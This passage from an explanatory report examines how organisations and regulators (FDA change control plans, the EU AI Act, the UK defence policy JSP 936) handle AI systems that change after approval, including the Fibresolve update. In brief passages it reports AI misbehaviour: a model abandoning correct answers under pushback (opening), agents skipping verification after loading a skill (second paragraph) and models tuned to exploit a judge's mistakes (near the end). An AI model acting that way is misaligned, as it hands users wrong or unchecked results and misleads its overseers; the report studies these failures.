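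Asking the model to insist on reasons may not be enough. When Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason, the share of right answers it abandoned fell only from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent. A reason can also be convincing and false. To test models, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) has a language model invent persuasive arguments and citations for both wrong and right answers. The agent therefore has to look up the cited source or run the program, because a plausible argument can support a wrong answer.

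The best way to tell whether a lasting instruction helps is to compare results on the same tasks with and without it. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) made 947 such comparisons and found that results were worse with the skill in 87. Some of these came from runs that had crashed, so a team should repeat a comparison before blaming the skill. In others, the agent had found the skill and then skipped verification or wasted steps because of it. The team should also include tasks outside the skill's purpose, in case the agent applies it where it doesn't belong.

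The source of each line in a shared instruction file is easy to trace, because software teams already record who changed it and when. Saved memories are harder to trace. Claude Code stores them in the user's own folder by default, so colleagues who review the project's file will not see them, and two people on the same project may be using differently configured agents. Memories are also the agent's version of what the user said, so a memory system could let the user check each one against the words that prompted it, as TEIRESIAS did with new rules.

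An organisation can then limit who may instruct the agent on which subjects. Any operator might be allowed to correct the current task, but a change that will affect other people's work would need approval from someone who knows the subject. A hydrologist could approve the flood skill but not changes to how the agent handles payments.

Such rights should depend on an operator's record as well as on rank. In the example above, accepting every objection does more good than harm if the operator disputes fewer than 8.9 per cent of correct answers. If an operator reviews 33 answers that others have independently confirmed and disputes none, the organisation can be 95 per cent confident that the operator's rate is below that threshold. The answers should resemble ordinary work, and the operator should not know that they are a test. The organisation also has to estimate how many real errors the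 operator catches, since someone who never objects to anything would pass this test.

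## Approving a system that will change after approval: medical devices, the EU AI Act and UK defence

A company can decide who may instruct its programming agent, but the maker of a diagnostic system needs a regulator's permission to sell it, and the regulator bases that permission on evidence about one version. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, describes this as a problem in both American and European law, because approval in both was designed for a product that does not change. American and European regulators have begun to approve some changes in advance, since requiring a new application for every change would prevent anyone from telling such a system anything quickly.

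### The plan that FDA approves in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply again. Most AI devices take the "510(k)" route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that 510(k) applications took a median of 151 days in 2024. At that pace, a company that significantly changed its model every three months would always have an application pending.

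A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer make planned changes to a device without applying again and waiting for approval. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews them together. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three parts described in the 2024 edition. The guidance also covers when a change still needs a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

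The plan's first part, the *description of modifications*, lists each intended change. One of FDA's invented examples is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, while keeping its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) within a fixed margin of the original. The manufacturer also states how often it will make changes, whether people or software will make them, and whether every device will get the same version. FDA allows "local" changes for one hospital or one patient if the plan explains which local conditions justify them.

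The second part, the *modification protocol*, covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. It compares each new version with the last version and the original, because small losses can add up over many updates, as they can with repeated edits to a language model. If a change fails its test and the plan is at fault, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change.

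The third part, the *impact assessment*, compares the benefits and risks of each change by itself, then covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This work grows quickly with the number of changes, since ten optional changes form 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations. That is a good reason for FDA's advice to include only a limited number of specific changes.

A plan does not cover every improvement. In another version of the monitor example, retraining does not improve the alarms but lets the model predict instability before it begins. Although patients might gain more from this than from fewer false alarms, the manufacturer has to apply again before advertising the new ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The guidance is only advice, but manufacturers have to follow an authorised plan. Departing from it would generally make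 the device "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA could seize it.

Retraining suits this arrangement because a manufacturer can describe the procedure without knowing what the new data will contain. A doctor's correction is harder to plan for, because the manufacturer can't list a rule that nobody has thought of yet. It could describe a type of rule and the tests that every rule of that type must pass. FDA might or might not find this specific enough. It says that whether a change qualifies depends on the device and its risks, and encourages manufacturers to ask before they apply.

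Few devices had plans at first. Almarie and colleagues found them in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 AI devices (16.7 per cent) that FDA authorised in 2024, and more than half of the 28 were in radiology. They suggest that manufacturers were unsure how to use the plans. Manufacturers had also submitted most of these devices before FDA finalised the guidance that December. The count does not show how many manufacturers later changed a device under a plan.

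### One plan in use

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company IMVARIA, is a rare documented case. It analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes its output as additional information for doctors deciding on a referral. The first version used only the scan. The second adds another neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Doctors already used forced vital capacity to assess the disease, so human knowledge guided the choice of input, and training determined how much it counted.

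*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had IPF. The first version found 34 of the 83 and wrongly flagged 29 other patients. The second found 37 and wrongly flagged 26. The versions disagreed about ten patients, and these totals imply that the new one was right about eight of them and the old one about two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time. The paper reports a p-value of 1.00, but that appears to come from comparing the number of patients each version flagged, which was 63 for both.

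The plan required the new version to meet the original targets, a sensitivity above 30 per cent and a specificity (the share of patients without IPF whom the software does not flag) above 80 per cent. The company also had to show that neither figure had fallen by ten percentage points or more. It did not have to show that the new version was better. The new version passed easily, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −1.2 to +9.1 points for the change in sensitivity. But ten points is a generous margin for software that finds 41 per cent of cases, because a drop that large would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to find.

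The study that supported the original authorisation used the same 300 patients. Reusing them makes the comparison precise and cheap, but it also makes the test easier to pass by luck. If a worthless update has a 5 per cent chance of passing, a company that tries ten of them has about a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes, assuming the results are independent. FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about it. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, whose affiliations include IMVARIA, acknowledge that their test was not a new independent validation.

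The old version is still used for patients with no recorded lung capacity, who made up 29 of the 300. A hospital with Fibresolve therefore has two versions, and a doctor who questions a result needs to know which one produced it.

The public record is unclear about when FDA approved the plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say it was part of the original authorisation. FDA (2025) lists "Fibresolve (with PCCP)" as a separate clearance, dated 7 November 2025, and FDA's letter to the company confirms that this review included the plan. The approval date determines which plan governed the update.

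### What the EU AI Act treats as a new system

The FDA regulates only certain kinds of product, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers systems in every industry. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) identifies this as a core difference between the two approaches to software that keeps learning. The Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are, or are part of, products that already need an outside safety check, including many medical devices.

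None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing how the Act applies to medical devices, so manufacturers will have to check the rules again before 2028.

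A *provider* develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a *deployer* uses it. Before release, a high-risk system goes through a *conformity assessment*, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new assessment, even if the same deployer keeps using the system.

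Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider determined at the first assessment do not count as substantial if the technical documentation describes them. This resembles FDA's plan, but the Act gives much less detail about what the provider must document. Annex IV requires a description of the changes and of the technical means of keeping the system compliant.

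If someone other than the provider, such as a deployer, substantially modifies a high-risk system, Article 25 makes them its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider is then no longer responsible for that particular system, but generally has to give the new provider the information and technical access it needs.

Several other articles affect a system that people can instruct:

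| Article | What the Act requires | Example for a tellable system |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Automatic logs of events, including ones that may lead to a substantial modification | A log of which rules were active for each result |
| 13 | Instructions for deployers, including any changes determined in advance | A list of the rules that a hospital may add |
| 14 | Design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | A doctor can see and reverse the effect of a rule |
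| 15(4) | Measures against feedback loops in systems that keep learning | A check that the system does not retrain on its own mistakes |

### A hospital adds a rule

Suppose a hospital uses scanning software like Fibresolve in a region where many people keep pigeons. Bird droppings and feathers can cause a different lung disease that looks like IPF on a scan. A lung specialist asks for a rule that if a patient keeps birds, the software should report "indeterminate" instead of IPF.

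In a typical year the hospital scans 100 bird keepers, of whom 20 have IPF. The software flags nine of the 20 and wrongly flags ten of the other 80. The rule prevents ten false findings but also hides nine correct ones. The specialist may have noticed only the false ones. The legal position depends largely on who adds the rule and how.

| How the rule gets in | United States | European Union | Who tests it |
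|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital switches on an option that the manufacturer has already validated | Configuration | Configuration | Manufacturer, before sale |
| The manufacturer adds the rule under a plan approved in advance | Planned change | Probably a planned change | Manufacturer, following the plan |
| The hospital writes the rule itself | Unsettled | Probably a substantial modification | Hospital |

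American law is least clear about the last case, because FDA's plans belong to manufacturers, so a hospital cannot use one by itself. In the hospital's favour, federal law protects doctors' freedom to use an authorised device as they judge best, and practitioners who alter devices solely for their own practice do not have to register as manufacturers. But a hospital is not an individual practitioner, and software that changes the result for every bird keeper looks more like a modified product than one doctor's judgement.

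The hospital could also argue that its rule is a separate piece of decision support. Some decision-support software is not legally a device if doctors can review the reasons for its advice, but this exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images. The rule does not analyse the scan itself, but it is useless without the program that does.

In Europe, the second case is uncertain because the exception in Article 43(4) is for systems that "continue to learn", which the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) describe as adapting automatically. On a narrow reading, a rule that a specialist dictates does not qualify, even if the provider planned for it. On a broader reading, the exception isn't needed, because the definition in Article 3(23) already excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment. The broader reading fits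 that definition better. It would also be odd for the law to allow automatic changes more readily than ones that a person has reviewed.

When the hospital writes the rule itself, the main dispute is whether the rule affects compliance. The rule cuts the software's sensitivity among bird keepers from 45 per cent to zero, and accuracy is one of the Act's requirements, although the hospital could argue that the network is unchanged and that "indeterminate" is a cautious answer. The hospital would be in a stronger position if its doctors saw the original finding and then applied the rule themselves, because they would be deciding how to use the result. The same issue arises separately under European device law, where anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties, although hospitals can make devices for their own use under certain conditions.

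The hospital holds the most useful evidence, whoever has the legal duty. It can run the rule on old scans of bird keepers whose diagnosis is now certain. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the withheld findings were correct, it would need 59 wrong findings in a row, or about three years of cases. This rule would fail much sooner. Nearly half of the findings it withholds are correct, so there is about a 96 per cent chance that at least one of the first five patients has IPF.

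### What the patient has a right to know

The AI Act's right to an explanation usually would not help a patient whose finding the rule withheld. Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. But the right covers only the uses listed in Annex III. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device, so Article 86 does not apply to it. Annex III does include systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, so a scanner program that did this would be covered.

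If Article 86 applied, the hospital might argue that it only had to explain that software analysed the scan and a doctor made the decision. The patient could reply that the rule was a main element, because the result would have been different without it. The patient has the better argument. An honest explanation would be that the software found signs of IPF, but the hospital withholds that finding from people who keep birds. Even a heat map that accurately reflected the network's analysis of the scan could not show this, because the rule acts after the network has finished.

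European data protection law also gives people the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic of decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. This right would not normally cover a diagnosis if a doctor was involved. However, the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case (2023) that a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A patient could argue that the same is true of a scan result that doctors nearly always follow, and the hospital could answer that its doctors also examine the patient.

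FDA's guidance is mainly about telling a device's users, usually clinicians, what has changed, how well the new version performs and which version they have. FDA also asks whether a manufacturer that can rerun old scans on an updated model will do so, and whether it will tell patients whose results change in a way that matters. Other duties to patients come from medical consent law and from individual states. Texas, for example, requires practitioners to disclose their use of AI in diagnosis.

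### UK defence: the organisation approves its own changes

Britain's armed forces follow an internal policy, the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), and do not need an outside regulator's approval before an analyst changes a rule. In the policy, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice. Under the ethical principles at the start (also in AGORA's unofficial copy, 2024), those responsible for a system must reduce the risk of harm as the system learns, changes or moves to a new use.

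Whenever a team updates an AI system, it must test both the new behaviour and the old, because the Ministry wants to catch "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses one ability while learning another. The team must keep all data that influences the output under configuration management, which means controlling and recording each version. It must also monitor performance in service and check that the system stays within the conditions it was approved for. If users will modify the system in the field, its planners should decide beforehand how to control and assure those changes.

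The analyst in Anglova who wrote a rule during an attack would probably have broken this policy, because the rule influenced the output and nobody tested old or new behaviour before it took effect. The analyst could argue that writing rules was the normal way to use the software, and that its approval covered this. That defence works only if somebody had assured a range of permitted rules in advance. The policy contains no exception for urgency, but it lets teams depart from a requirement they cannot meet if they assess and manage the added risk.

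The policy also covers people and machines that learn from each other. Assurance must then cover the behaviour of each team separately. This is logical but expensive, since two units that start with identical software will soon have different configurations.

JSP 936 sets no pass marks or minimum numbers of tests. The level of assurance depends on the risk from a wrong output, and the armed forces must not adopt a system if the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk. In its cover note, the ministry describes the policy as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. It promised to review the policy at least every two years, so the first review was due by November 2026.

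### Engineering for permitted change

These rules leave most of the practical work to engineers. The first step is to limit what people can tell the system. The scanner's manufacturer could let hospitals add rules that withhold findings for any of ten listed exposures, such as birds or asbestos, but not rules that create findings. If each hospital can use at most two of the ten rules, there are 56 possible configurations instead of 1,024, few enough to test them all. The FDA suggests similar "guardrails" for devices that update themselves.

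The next step is a regression test, which checks that a change has not broken anything that worked before. The bird rule should not change any other patient's result, so even one such change in the archive would reveal a programming error. A retrained network is harder to check because some results are supposed to change, as ten did with Fibresolve, and a doctor may have to review each one.

If the system writes reports in ordinary language, engineers may use another language model to judge whether the new reports are as good as the old ones. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that FDA's guidance on change plans sets no standards for such judges. A 2026 FDA discussion paper suggests retesting modified devices on benchmarks, but does not specify what evidence a manufacturer needs when such a judge has selected the change. *When evaluation becomes intervention*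 proposes an independent clinical test, which is sensible because a model tuned to score well with a judge may also learn the judge's mistakes.

Engineers can then run the new version in *shadow mode*, where it processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for coordinating clinical care, requires regression tests and a period in shadow mode before an updated system gets more autonomy. It also sends ambiguous or conflicting instructions to a person for review, so that the software doesn't resolve them silently. Shadow mode would show the hospital each finding that the bird rule would hide, but not how doctors react to the word "indeterminate", because they would still be getting the old results.

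To learn that, the hospital has to release the change, perhaps to one clinic first. A small release reveals only common problems. If a change seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a first stage of 300 patients has a 26 per cent chance of including at least one such case.

Rollback, or returning to the previous version, limits the damage from problems that appear later. FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for it, and *ClinGuard* keeps a record of each version so that a hospital can restore it. But rollback restores only the software. While the bird rule was active, doctors may have diagnosed fewer bird keepers with IPF. If the manufacturer then retrains the network on the hospital's diagnoses, the network may learn to overlook the disease in bird keepers, even after the rule is removed. Article 15(4) of the AI Act is aimed at this kind of feedback loop. To prevent it, the manufacturer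 needs a log showing which diagnoses the rule could have influenced.

The assurance case has to change when the system does. For the bird rule, it might contain the claim that withheld findings are rarely correct, supported by the test on old scans. The hospital would attach the claim to one version of the software and the rule, and decide in advance what evidence would overturn the claim. If a biopsy later confirmed IPF in a patient whose finding the rule had withheld, the hospital could suspend the rule while it investigated. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed a more automatic process in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (2015), in which monitoring data update the confidence in each claim while the system runs.

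Fibresolve provides evidence for some of these methods. IMVARIA fixed the permitted change and the pass marks in advance, compared the new version with the old and kept the old one available. But all the results that Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report come from scans taken between 2005 and 2018. They describe continuous monitoring as part of the plan, but give no figures from hospitals that have used the second version.
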